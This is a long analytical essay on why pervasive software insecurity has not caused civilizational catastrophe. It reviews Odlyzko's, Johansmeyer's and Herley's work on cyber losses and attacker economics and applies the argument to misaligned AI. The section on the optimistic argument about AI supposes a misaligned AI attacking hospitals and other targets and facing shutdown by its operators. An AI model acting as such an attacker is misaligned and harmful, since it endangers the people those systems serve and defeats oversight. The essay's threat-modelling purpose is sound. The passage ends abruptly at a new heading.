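# Why pervasive software insecurity has not produced civilizational catastrophe

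## The question and the argument built on it

Computer security means keeping computers, and whatever depends on them, under their owners' control. Nearly every kind of software contains flaws that outsiders can exploit, and they have done so for decades. The harm has been expensive but has not come near a civilizational catastrophe, defined here as a loss of essential services or government across many countries that nobody repairs within months. People have tried to explain why since at least the early 2000s. Their explanations now bear on the argument that because badly secured software did not ruin the world, badly secured artificial intelligence may not either.

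The gap looks strange because of a rule that security engineers often repeat, that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. Taken literally, the rule means that an attacker needs one unblocked flaw while the defender has to close all of them, so nearly everyone should come to ruin nearly every day. The Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), pointed out how badly this fits the fact that most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed. Nor can good habits explain it. Most users neglect even very basic precautions, as Herley noted in *When Does Targeting Make Sense for an Attacker?* (2013), and yet the two billion people then online seemed to get more good than harm from the internet. (His own explanation is economic: an attack on millions of people has to pay on average, and many attacks do not.)

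### Terms and attackers

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a known flaw into a usable exploit takes work, and often nobody does it. A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but only on machines where someone installs it, so attackers can keep using a flaw long after the manufacturer has fixed it.

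Three types of malicious program matter most here. A *worm* copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *Ransomware* locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock it. A *wiper* permanently destroys data. These categories overlap, since a worm can carry ransomware or a wiper.

Attackers differ mainly in what they want. Criminals want money, while states want intelligence and sometimes sabotage. In 2017 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, launched the NotPetya attack against Ukraine, and the program quickly spread to major companies around the world, as Johansmeyer recounts in *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. Activists deface websites or leak companies' files to publicize a cause or embarrass an opponent. Hobbyists break in out of curiosity or to impress their friends. These groups overlap (some criminals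 work for states part of the time), but an attacker's aim greatly affects how much damage they are willing to cause.

### Odlyzko's essay

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who had spent much of his career at Bell Labs and AT&T Labs, gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019). He rejected two claims that, he wrote, security specialists had made to the public for decades. The first was that they could build truly secure systems if they had enough money and enough control over development. The second was that without such systems there would be a "digital Pearl Harbor", a sudden and gigantic disaster.

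He contrasted the promise with the engineering record. Programmers still find serious bugs in open-source software that has been widely used for years. Some decades-old flaws are in the basic architecture of modern processors and will take many years to remove. The worst weaknesses are in people, who cannot be re-engineered.

He compared the threat with the attacks of September 11, Hurricane Sandy, the Fukushima meltdown and the financial crash of 2008, all of which were far larger than anything a hacker had done. He asked whether any digital disaster had hurt a large population anywhere near as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017. Most of the prominent digital disasters came from ordinary programming bugs and operators' mistakes, with no attacker involved. He also observed that simple tools for strengthening security, which required no redesign, had been available for several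 decades, and that nothing terrible had happened even though organisations mostly did not use them.

Odlyzko concluded from this that the "bean counters", the accountants and managers whom specialists blamed for underfunding security, had been right, and this conclusion made the essay notorious. Calls to rebuild computing from the ground up go back to the Ware Report of 1970, but the response was a gradual rise in spending and a long series of minor patches. Odlyzko called this muddling through and claimed only that it was good enough and could continue, not that it was optimal. Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019) quotes a passage from the essay's revised version of March 2019, which argues that technologists were mistaken to seek absolute security for cyberspace, when the real task was to reduce risk in a human world where cyberspace played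 a relatively small role.

The title of Odlyzko's paper somewhat overstates his thesis. He expected at least one digital Pearl Harbor, "almost surely", and held that society can affect only the frequency and severity of such events, as with earthquakes and storms. In *The curious incident of the dog that didn't bark*, Turnbull highlights Odlyzko's example of the Carrington Event, a solar storm that knocked out telegraphs in 1859. A repeat today would by some estimates do trillions of dollars of damage, and many of the measures that would help a power grid survive it would also help the grid survive an attack. Odlyzko's claim is therefore that digital attack is one of several hazards, not obviously the most urgent, and that preparing to recover from any of them is worth the money.

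### Chewing gum and baling wire

If systems are insecure but disasters have not occurred, something other than secure software must be limiting the harm. Odlyzko's earliest version of this part of the argument is in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security* (2003), which uses the fax signature as its main example.

In the 1980s, while cryptographers were designing digital signatures that nobody could forge, businesses adopted the fax machine, whose signatures anyone could forge by copying them from one page to another. This did not harm commerce. People did not use faxes for final contracts of substantial value, such as the purchase of a house, so a forger could seldom gain much from a single page. The phone company had a record of the call, the firms at both ends had paper trails, and an unexpectedly large transfer drew scrutiny. A successful fraud therefore had to get past several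 independent checks at once. Odlyzko argued that technology of this kind need only act as a "speed bump" that slows an attack until the other protections have time to work.

In his slides *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, Odlyzko argues that half a century of evidence shows people can neither build secure systems nor live with them. He calls cyberspace "horribly insecure" but says there have been no big disasters. An example in the 2003 paper illustrates why people cannot live with secure systems. Good secretaries sign for their bosses all the time, which keeps work moving, and a truly secure office would stop them from doing so.

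*Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010), the abstract of a conference keynote, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Money, property and people stay in the physical world, with its courts, banks and police, and society has used its defences to make up for the defects of the digital world. Odlyzko contrasts this with John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that cyberspace was a new realm apart from the physical world. If Barlow had been right, and transactions depended on mathematical relationships alone, an attacker who stole a password or broke an encryption key could do unlimited damage. Odlyzko's prototypical example is electronic voting. Every deployed system turned out to be suspect, and the remedy was a paper record that officials can audit afterwards. Paper ballots are open to tampering too, but people have long practice in controlling it.

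Attackers' own failings also help. Even a clever attacker who avoids mistakes usually needs accomplices to profit on a large scale, for instance to launder the money, and each of them can blunder. Odlyzko also recommended that engineers "build dirty" by keeping logs that an intruder cannot erase, checking transactions against their context, connecting many dissimilar components, and scrambling the deployed code so that attackers must decipher it before they can use it. He defended "security through obscurity", normally a term of abuse among specialists, because attackers have limited resources. He noted that many weaknesses had long been widely known without anyone exploiting them.

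### Reception

The theoretical computer scientist Richard Lipton heard an early version of the talk and wrote in *Breaking all the security rules* (2010) that he liked it for its controversial points. The 2019 essay reached a wider audience. The law blog barnoldlaw (2019) called it "provokingly contrarian". Adam Shostack wrote in *Cybersecurity is not very important* that he thought he agreed with it more than he disagreed. The editor of the security newsletter Cipher wondered in an *Editor's Letter* (2019) whether the field was more about practicality than science.

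In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist with a large readership, recommended the essay but repeated a reservation he had made about two similar pieces. He worried that the good record so far would change once computers could act physically, because automation and autonomy would make computer security "a matter of life and death". Readers left some fifty comments on the post, many hostile, and the most useful exchange is about who bears the losses from insecurity.

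The exchange began when one commenter dared anyone who believed that things were fine to sell insurance against cyberattacks. Another answered that companies already do something similar when they watch what happens to other firms, decide on a fairly limited response and in effect insure themselves. A third objected that the companies were gambling with other people's lives, since those who take the risk are not the ones who stand to lose the most from it. A fourth had already argued in economic terms that security is a public good, and that the public bears the losses when a manufacturer of internet-connected gadgets skips even a modest investment in it. Buyers cannot judge the security of such products for themselves, and fire codes exist because buyers have the same problem with buildings.

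The objection seriously weakens Odlyzko's praise of the bean counters. A company's security budget reflects what the company itself expects to lose. If most of the loss falls on customers and strangers, a small budget is poor evidence that the total loss is small. The objection weakens his observation that disasters have not occurred much less, because people would have noticed a catastrophe even if it had fallen entirely on third parties.

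Another complaint in the same thread was that the worst events in this field are also the rarest, so a quiet past is weak evidence about the future. Dan Geer, a security analyst whose 1998 post Odlyzko credits with prompting many people to rethink absolute security, makes a related argument in an essay for the Hoover Institution. He argues that complexity hides how systems depend on one another. This hidden dependence makes simultaneous failures more likely and produces a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events make up much of the total. Geer concludes that complexity undermines security. Odlyzko holds nearly the opposite view, that messiness helps protect us. Both may be right if messiness hinders an attacker who wants one particular target, while shared components expose thousands of targets at once.

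### The optimistic argument about AI

Odlyzko was writing about human attackers. The argument about AI borrows his reasoning and takes it one step further. It concerns *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not hate anyone, or have any feelings at all. It is enough that its training left it with a goal that differs from the intended one and that it acts on that goal competently. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

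1. Software has long been pervasively exploitable. Capable attackers could find a way into most systems that they cared to enter.
2. The harm stayed bounded. Johansmeyer, for one, puts the economic impact of cyber catastrophes at about $300 billion over 25 years.
3. Identifiable limits kept it bounded. The outcome had causes that one can name and study, and luck was not the main one.
4. Those limits would also hold against a misaligned AI.

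Therefore AI need not be catastrophic even if its developers have left flaws in its training or in the controls around it.

The conclusion is only that AI developers need not get everything right to avoid ruin. It allows for serious accidents and large bills, and it gives no reason to stop working on safety, just as Odlyzko gave none for neglecting security. The belief that developers must get everything right comes from applying the weakest-link rule to AI, and the optimist argues that this rule has already failed once as a prediction.

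The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and whether that premise is true depends on where the limits come from. *Attacker-side limits* come from the attacker's costs, numbers, skills, aims or fear of punishment, while *target-side limits* come from the systems under attack and the people who run and repair them.

Suppose a gang puts ransomware on a hospital's network. The gang wants to be paid, so it has a reason to keep the data recoverable. It has perhaps a dozen members, who can manage only so many victims at a time and want to stay out of prison. The hospital has backups on a disconnected drive, nurses who can chart on paper for a week, and a neighbouring hospital that can take its emergencies. If the attacker were a misaligned AI instead, the hospital would still have these defences on the first day of the attack. But the wish for payment, the shortage of people and the fear of prison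 limited the gang, and someone would have to show that the AI has the same limits or equivalent ones.

Some of Odlyzko's defences depend on both the target and the attacker. Scrambled code is a feature of the target, but how well it protects depends on how much time and patience attackers have. The phone records and paper trails that back up a faxed signature also belong to the target, but the difficulty of faking them all together depends partly on the skill and number of forgers.

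An optimist can therefore defend premise 4 in two ways. One is to argue that a misaligned AI would face attacker-side limits, such as the cost of computing power or the risk that its operators discover it and shut it down. The other is to concede that it would not face such limits and argue that the target-side limits would be enough on their own. The historical record is weaker evidence for the second defence than it may seem, because the attackers Odlyzko describes were human, and both kinds of limit held them back at the same time.

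## How large the losses have been

The second premise of the optimistic argument is that the harm stayed bounded. Testing it requires a scale of losses, because writers on cyberattacks use "catastrophe" for events whose costs differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Three sizes of harm

A *costly incident* hurts one organisation or a few. The average ransomware attack lasts 25 days and costs $5.3 million, and the largest single loss now exceeds $500 million, according to the insurance broker Willis in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Thefts can be larger. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to *Who Pays?* by the think tank CSIS. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that the median annual loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million in fifteen years.

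A *systemic incident* hits many organisations at once, usually through software or a supplier they share. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, calls such an event a "cyber catastrophe" if it costs more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and has a significant number of victims. He borrowed the word "catastrophe" from insurers, who use it loosely. The United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them minor, according to his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026). His definition excludes the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax and the 2025 attack on the carmaker JLR because each had a single direct victim.

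The definition of a *civilizational catastrophe* is based on lost services and slow repair and includes no monetary threshold. Economists who want a number use shares of national output. Eling and Schnell found in *The Impact Of Extreme Cyber Events On Capital Markets* that most published cyber scenarios involve losses of up to 2% of GDP and a few very extreme ones reach 10%, while research on other disasters considers declines of 15% or more, such as those in world wars. For the United States, 2% is roughly $600 billion, about 750 times Johansmeyer's threshold, and 15% is roughly $4.5 trillion. Even a 15% fall might not meet the definition, since a country can go through a severe slump while its hospitals, water supply and government keep working.

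### Twenty-four events

Johansmeyer published his full dataset in *Rewriting History* (2026). He gathered 93 public estimates, from twenty sources, for 24 events between 1998 and 2024. Ten events had only one estimate or several identical ones, so he used that figure. For six others, the estimates were close together, and he used either the average or the figure from the most credible source. For seven, the estimates diverged widely, and he had to choose one using his own judgement. The remaining event, the 1998 Chernobyl virus, had a single source, which gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

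| Event | Year | Estimate in dollars of the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $11.1 billion | $21.7 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |
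| CrowdStrike | 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The table shows his five largest events and three later ones. All 24 events add up to about $356 billion. (A summary by category in the same paper comes to $378 billion, but his average of $14.8 billion per event matches the lower total.) SoBig and MyDoom, two worms that spread by email, account for 41% of the $356 billion. NotPetya, which many people call the costliest cyberattack in history, ranks tenth by loss. Events up to 2004 make up 82% of the total, and no event since 2009 has reached the average.

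His earlier total, in The Loop in 2024, was about $300 billion. He has since added four events from 2023 and 2024 (MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and CrowdStrike), but the 2026 paper puts their combined losses at only $5.3 billion, so most of the increase must come from additions or changes among the older events. His earlier estimates for the same four events were $5.7 billion in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* and $8–10 billion in an interview with War on the Rocks.

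States caused a small part of the damage. The headline of Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts their share at $40 billion over 26 years, or about 11% of the total. That matches the combined losses from Yaha, NotPetya and WannaCry. Yaha, which came out of the conflict between India and Pakistan, accounts for over half of those losses, but its figure is based on only one estimate.

Cyber losses are modest compared with those from natural disasters. In the 2026 paper, Johansmeyer puts the cost of natural disasters at $320 billion in 2024 alone, against just over $130 billion for the worst cyber year, 2003. His slides give $635.8 billion for the same year's disasters, nearly double, but the $318 billion he gave War on the Rocks supports the paper's figure. The comparison somewhat understates cyber losses, because a year's disaster total includes many small storms and floods, while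 his cyber total omits any event that cost less than $800 million or had only one victim.

The losses Johansmeyer omits are large. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this directly, mostly to fraud. Businesses lose another $200 billion to theft and clean-up costs, and extra spending on defence makes up the rest. On the central estimate, one year of ordinary cybercrime costs more than all 24 of Johansmeyer's catastrophes combined. The harm has been large in total but spread thinly across many victims. Similarly, in Willis's ransomware claims, incidents that began at a supplier produced 42% of notifications but only 5% of costs.

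### Why the estimates are weak

Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) is the classic explanation of how such estimates go wrong. It examines surveys that estimate a whole population's losses from those that respondents report.

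Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so a single unverified claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Other respondents' errors cannot cancel an exaggerated claim, because nobody can report a loss below zero and there is no upper limit on what they can report. Because victims are rare, the estimate also depends on very few people. If 2% of the population are victims, the survey includes about twenty of them, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, one of those twenty accounts for about half the estimate.

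A few answers can greatly change a survey's estimate of losses. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from a survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its $15.6 billion estimate. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either identity theft fell sharply in 2006 and then recovered, or the figures are mostly noise. Florêncio and Herley concluded that such surveys cannot be trusted at all. GovAI's estimate also rests on victim surveys, though large ones. A large sample reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Florêncio and Herley estimated that a survey would need over a million respondents to measure phishing losses as accurately as credit-card fraud is measured.

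Johansmeyer's figures have a different weakness. Many come from popular lists of "worst viruses" copied from one another, and those for the early worms often trace back to mi2g, a security consultancy that published its figures without describing a method. Critics at the time accused the firm of spreading fear. Johansmeyer nevertheless treats it as an expert source, and he used its estimates to choose or support his figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of his total.

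He was also less skeptical of old estimates than of new ones. For SoBig, Klez and ILOVEYOU, he chose figures from the upper end of the range. For MOVEit, a mass theft of data through a file-transfer program, he chose $1 billion, although published estimates ran from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. He had good reasons to reject the high figures, which multiplied the number of stolen records by a standard $165 each. Losses that large would have cost one small reinsurer nearly 80% of its annual premium income. The insurers he asked also all put the total below $1 billion, but nobody tested the SoBig estimates in this way.

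This means the apparent decline in losses since 2004 is not a firm trend, because it disappears with a different choice of published figures. If we use the lowest figure in his final table for every event up to 2004 and the highest for every event from 2017 on, the two groups come to about $85 billion each before inflation. That selection is deliberately unfavourable to the claim of a decline, and it relies on a model from the research organisation RAND that allowed up to $57 billion for NotPetya.

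Other errors lead to underestimates. The $1.6 billion figure for the attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American insurers and clinics, is what its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose, and excludes the losses of clinics that went unpaid. GovAI's total leaves out lost business, stolen intellectual property and deaths. Estimates differ widely even for the best-known attacks, and those for WannaCry include about $1 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion.

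The claim that the harm stayed bounded holds even if these figures are far too low. If every entry in Johansmeyer's table were multiplied by ten, SoBig would have cost $730 billion, which is under 3% of one year's American output. That loss would have been spread over many countries, and essential services kept running throughout. But the weak figures make it hard to identify a trend or project how bad the next event could be.

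### The base-rate argument

John Halstead, who co-wrote GovAI's estimate, had already drawn an optimistic conclusion from the record in a 2025 interview for Transformer, *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. He said that his team leaned towards "the more cyber-chill takes", partly because the base rate of damage, meaning what past attacks have cost, "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, possibly the most expensive attack ever, cost $10 billion, and very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Anyone who predicts a world-changing attack therefore needs a specific reason to expect a loss far larger than any on record. He added that AI systems of the time faced "a very high capability bar", since a major attack involves many different tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

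Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in the same article that nobody has a database for systems without precedent, and that people "might feel safer than we are". Her objection applies more to the attacker-side limits than to the target-side ones, because hospitals and power companies have decades of practice with failures of all kinds.

Another difficulty is that a base rate calculated only from actual losses counts near misses as evidence of safety. Halstead later estimated, with Luca Righetti in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost about $100 billion each after modest changes to their code. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, and NotPetya's designers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. But $100 billion is less than a third of what natural disasters cost in 2024, so even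 these worst cases would have been far more expensive than the actual attacks without causing a collapse.

### What a quiet record can prove

The absence of a civilizational catastrophe so far is evidence about how likely one is, and simple statistics can measure its strength. The Morris worm, the first to spread widely over the internet, appeared in 1988. Counting from that year, 38 years had passed without a catastrophe by 2026. If every year had the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, independently of the other years, the chance of 38 years without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁸.

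That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.6%. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound, because any higher risk would have given the quiet record less than a one-in-twenty chance. Dividing three by the number of years gives a good approximation, here 3/38, or about 8%. A risk of that size gives a 55% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years, so the record alone cannot rule out better than even odds of one within a decade.

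The bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the true risk could be much lower. Treating every value of *p* as equally likely at the start and then updating on the 38 quiet years gives about a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. That figure is not reliable either, because it depends heavily on the starting assumption. It would take about 300 quiet years in total to bring the bound down to 1% a year.

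The early years are also weaker evidence than the later ones. In 1988 few essential services depended on a public network, so no worm could have brought them down. Counting only the nineteen years since 2007 gives a bound of about 15% a year.

Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays the same, and there are good reasons to doubt it. According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, but better security then made this much harder, and the recent major attacks have come from states. They think the main constraint is now the scarcity of "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without any user clicking on anything. When they surveyed experts, between July 2025 and January 2026, AI models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into exploits. They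 report that this changed dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. If elite exploits become common, losses from the years when they were rare will be a much weaker guide to future losses. Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* says US insurers still price cyber risk as though the threat were stable.

Survivorship bias is a smaller worry. A civilizational catastrophe in the sense used here would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence from the record is real evidence. The bound does not apply to catastrophes that kill everyone, because anyone able to look back would see a past without one, however high the risk had been. A more ordinary problem is that records get lost. Johansmeyer had to rely on what was still online about the worms of the early 2000s, and a medium-sized event could easily have dropped out of the record.

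### Heavy tails

The count of quiet years does not reflect the sizes of the events that did occur. Those sizes matter because cyber losses have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which one victim can lose thousands of times as much as another and a few victims account for much of the total.

Florêncio and Herley model the losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability density of a loss of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). As α falls towards 2, a tiny minority of victims bears nearly all the losses. The worst-hit fraction *P* of victims bears a share of the total equal to *P*^((α−2)/(α−1)). At α = 2.32, which fits American household wealth, the top 1% hold about a third of the total. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the top 1% of victims bore 59% of the losses (α of about 2.13). In complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, the top 1% bore nearly four-fifths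 (α of about 2.05).

These exponents also determine how quickly large losses become rare. The chance of exceeding a loss of a given size falls in proportion to that size raised to the power α − 1, so a loss ten times as large is only 11 to 21 times as rare, whereas under a bell curve it would be practically impossible.

The exponents describe the losses of individual people, and whole events may follow a different pattern. Johansmeyer's data allow a rough check. Ten of his events cost at least $13 billion, the cost of NotPetya, and two cost at least $72 billion, so events more than five times as large were five times as rare. If that pattern continued, events costing at least $1.3 trillion, a hundred times as much as NotPetya, would be a hundred times as rare. Since the ten events occurred over 27 years, one that large would be expected every 270 years. With the steepest published exponent,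 2.32, the interval would be nearly 1,200 years.

A risk of one in 270 years is about 0.4% a year, well below the 8% bound. The largest event of the next three centuries could still cost several times as much as all 24 events so far combined, and most people would not live to see it. Under this distribution, a generation without such an event is likely, so its absence is poor evidence that the average cost is low. The extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on ten uncertain numbers and extends far beyond the largest of them. Quick repair might make extreme losses less likely than it implies, or a component shared by most of the world's computers might make them more likely. A loss of $1.3 trillion would be very expensive, but it would be only around 1% of the world's annual output and not a civilizational catastrophe.

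### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers cannot wait 270 years for data, so they estimate the cost of hypothetical events. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, commissioned two of the best-known estimates, which Johansmeyer summarises. A 2015 report estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the northeastern United States would cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. A 2023 scenario of a broad attack on the global financial system put the cost at $3.5 trillion over five years. That is 350 times the cost of NotPetya at the time and nearly fifty times Johansmeyer's adjusted figure for SoBig.

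Losses are larger in other scenarios. In the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Stress Test Scenario* (2014), an insider plants hidden destructive code in a database product that companies use worldwide. The world loses $4.5 trillion of output over five years in the standard version and $15 trillion in the most extreme one, which the Centre called almost as severe as the financial crisis of 2007–2012. Most of the damage comes from an "information malaise", in which businesses and consumers stop trusting computers. No such loss of trust followed any of the 24 real events.

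A British scenario shows how much the choice of measure matters. In it, attackers cut the electricity of 9 to 13 million customers in the south and east of the country. Economic losses across sectors range from £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion, according to the ITRC summary, but the loss of national output over the following five years ranges from £49 billion to £442 billion. The output figures are not comparable with Johansmeyer's estimates. *Integrated Infrastructure* (2016) also states that the scenario is a stress test, not a prediction.

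Scenarios that more closely resemble a single failure produce estimates much closer to actual losses. In 2019 the broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm CyberCube put the loss from a widespread data theft from a large email provider at $19 billion (Claims Journal, *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk*, 2019). *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2022) ran six published scenarios through a single model of how a stoppage in one industry reduces output in the industries that depend on it, and found losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Eling's later account, *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, gives a maximum of $62 billion, or 0.3% of US GDP, for an attack on American hospitals. It puts the loss from the failure of a major cloud provider at $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion, not far from Johansmeyer's figure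 of $1.7 billion for the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a security company's faulty update rather than an attack.

The trillion-dollar scenarios have no such counterpart. The gap is especially wide for the power grid. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US grid as a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. This doesn't show that such an attack is impossible, and Eling warns that extreme losses are nearly impossible to estimate from past events alone. Much of the uncertainty comes from how much work an attack stops and how soon that work can restart. In his hospital scenario, these two factors change the cost of the same attack from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion.

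## What limits criminals: cost, choice of target and cashing out

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that the harm stayed bounded for reasons that researchers can identify and study. For criminals, the reason they have worked out most carefully is that most possible attacks would lose money. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the fullest account, treating an attacker as a business that has to cover its costs.

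### Attackers have to make a profit

Herley starts by pointing out that even if there had been two million cybercriminals, about a third as many as the world's software developers, the two billion internet users of the time would have outnumbered them by a thousand to one. The weakest-link rule assumes an attacker who keeps trying one victim until something works, but there are too few attackers for most users ever to face one like that.

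Attackers therefore have to choose, and those who want money choose attacks that pay. Herley writes the condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its average cost. The average gain takes in all the attacks that fail and earn nothing. The cost includes finding victims and converting whatever the attacker steals into money. If attacks cost nothing, the condition would always hold and the weakest-link rule would apply to everyone again. Herley argues that the cost is never zero. If sending spam were free, for instance, it would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

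How the cost grows with the number of victims matters as much as its size. An attack is *scalable* if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Worms and bulk phishing emails are scalable. An attack that needs separate work on each victim is not, and its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Scalable attacks reach millions of people, but they are conspicuous, so defenders respond and rival criminals copy them. They are also a minority of possible attacks, because a single step that needs a person's attention is enough to spoil the economics. The "Nigerian prince" fraud begins as bulk email, but then somebody has to write back to everyone who answers. (Language models can now do much of that writing, so some attacks that Herley classed as non-scalable may have changed category.)

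An attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer of them than one who attacks at scale, so each victim has to be worth more than average. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that this rules out nearly everybody, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure looks too low, because the Pareto curve that Florêncio and Herley used for American wealth would put it nearer 15%. Even at 15%, such an attacker, if rational, ignores most of the population.

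*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* replaces the weakest-link model with a *sum-of-effort* model, in which the attacker's profit depends on the combined defences of everyone attacked. The paper's example is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Suppose finding out a dog's name takes $1 worth of work, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and an account yields $2,000. Trying this on a million people costs $1 million and brings in $200,000. The customer with the bad password is safe because other people's passwords make the attack unprofitable.

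If the work cost 10 cents, the same scheme would make a profit of $100,000. Careless customers would then be in danger, even though nobody's password had changed.

### Finding the victims worth robbing

Attackers can do better than attacking people at random if they can tell who is worth the trouble. Herley calls a target *viable* if an attack on it would succeed and pay. Viability is invisible from outside, so the attacker has to rely on signs such as a person's occupation or address. If a small fraction *d* of the population is viable, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a person who shows the signs is viable as approximately

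*d* × P(signs | viable) ÷ P(signs | not viable)

Let *T* be the success rate at which the attacker breaks even. The attack pays only if the signs are at least *T*/*d* times as common among viable people as among the rest.

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. The signs must therefore be 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500 times more common among viable people than among the rest. For comparison, mammograms, by Herley's figures, flag about 94% of women who have breast cancer and 6.5% of those who do not, a ratio of only 14.5 after decades of effort and millions of examples to learn from. A criminal also has to find many viable victims before learning what they have in common.

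Automation lowers the cost of an attempt, and this factor falls in proportion. The break-even rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the profit from a success. If a success is worth $2,000 and each attempt costs $100, an attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. If software cuts the cost to $1, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the factor falls from 500 to 5, which a test as good as a mammogram can easily achieve. At 20 cents an attempt the factor is 1, and the attacker can attack everyone without looking for signs first.

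In a population of 10 million with 1,000 viable targets, an attacker who could identify those targets as accurately as a mammogram detects breast cancer would attack about 651,000 people and succeed against 940 of them, or one in 700. At $100 an attempt, the attacks would cost $65 million and bring in $1.9 million, so nobody would carry them out. At $1 an attempt, they would make a profit of over $1 million.

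In this example, robberies rise from zero to 940 purely because attacks become cheaper. A long period without a particular kind of attack may therefore mean only that the attack still costs too much to be worthwhile. This seriously weakens any argument from the past record, even if every attacker is human and wants nothing but money.

Some attacks will not get much cheaper. Reading passwords over people's shoulders, for example, still requires somebody to be in the room. Defenders can also make viable targets harder to recognise. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's paper, proposes phantom bank accounts that look real and waste the attacker's effort. But that defence also depends on attacks being expensive, because an attacker who spends $1 on each phantom loses much less than one who spends $100.

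### Turning access into money

The $2,000 in the example is what the attacker keeps after turning a break-in into usable money. Herley thinks this conversion is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so a thief who uses a stolen password to move money out of an account is likely to lose it again. The thief needs a *money mule*, a person who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method, often without knowing that it is stolen. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts to reverse them. Mules are scarce compared with stolen passwords, which would explain why the passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlock.

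Other stolen assets were worth even less. Criminals could sell access to a thousand hacked computers for about $100 to $180. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. These sums are small compared with what the popular image of cybercrime suggests, although Herley does not deny that some specialists made a good living.

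Cheaper break-ins do little to relieve this shortage of mules. If an attacker can already steal more passwords than the available mules can use, halving the cost of stealing them hardly increases the number of people robbed. That number would rise substantially only if automation also made recruiting mules cheaper, or if criminals found something to steal that needs no mules.

None of this restrains attackers who are not after money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan called himself lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks they would probably have got nothing from it. They had already done most of the damage they could, and made no money from it.

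### Ransomware found a buyer

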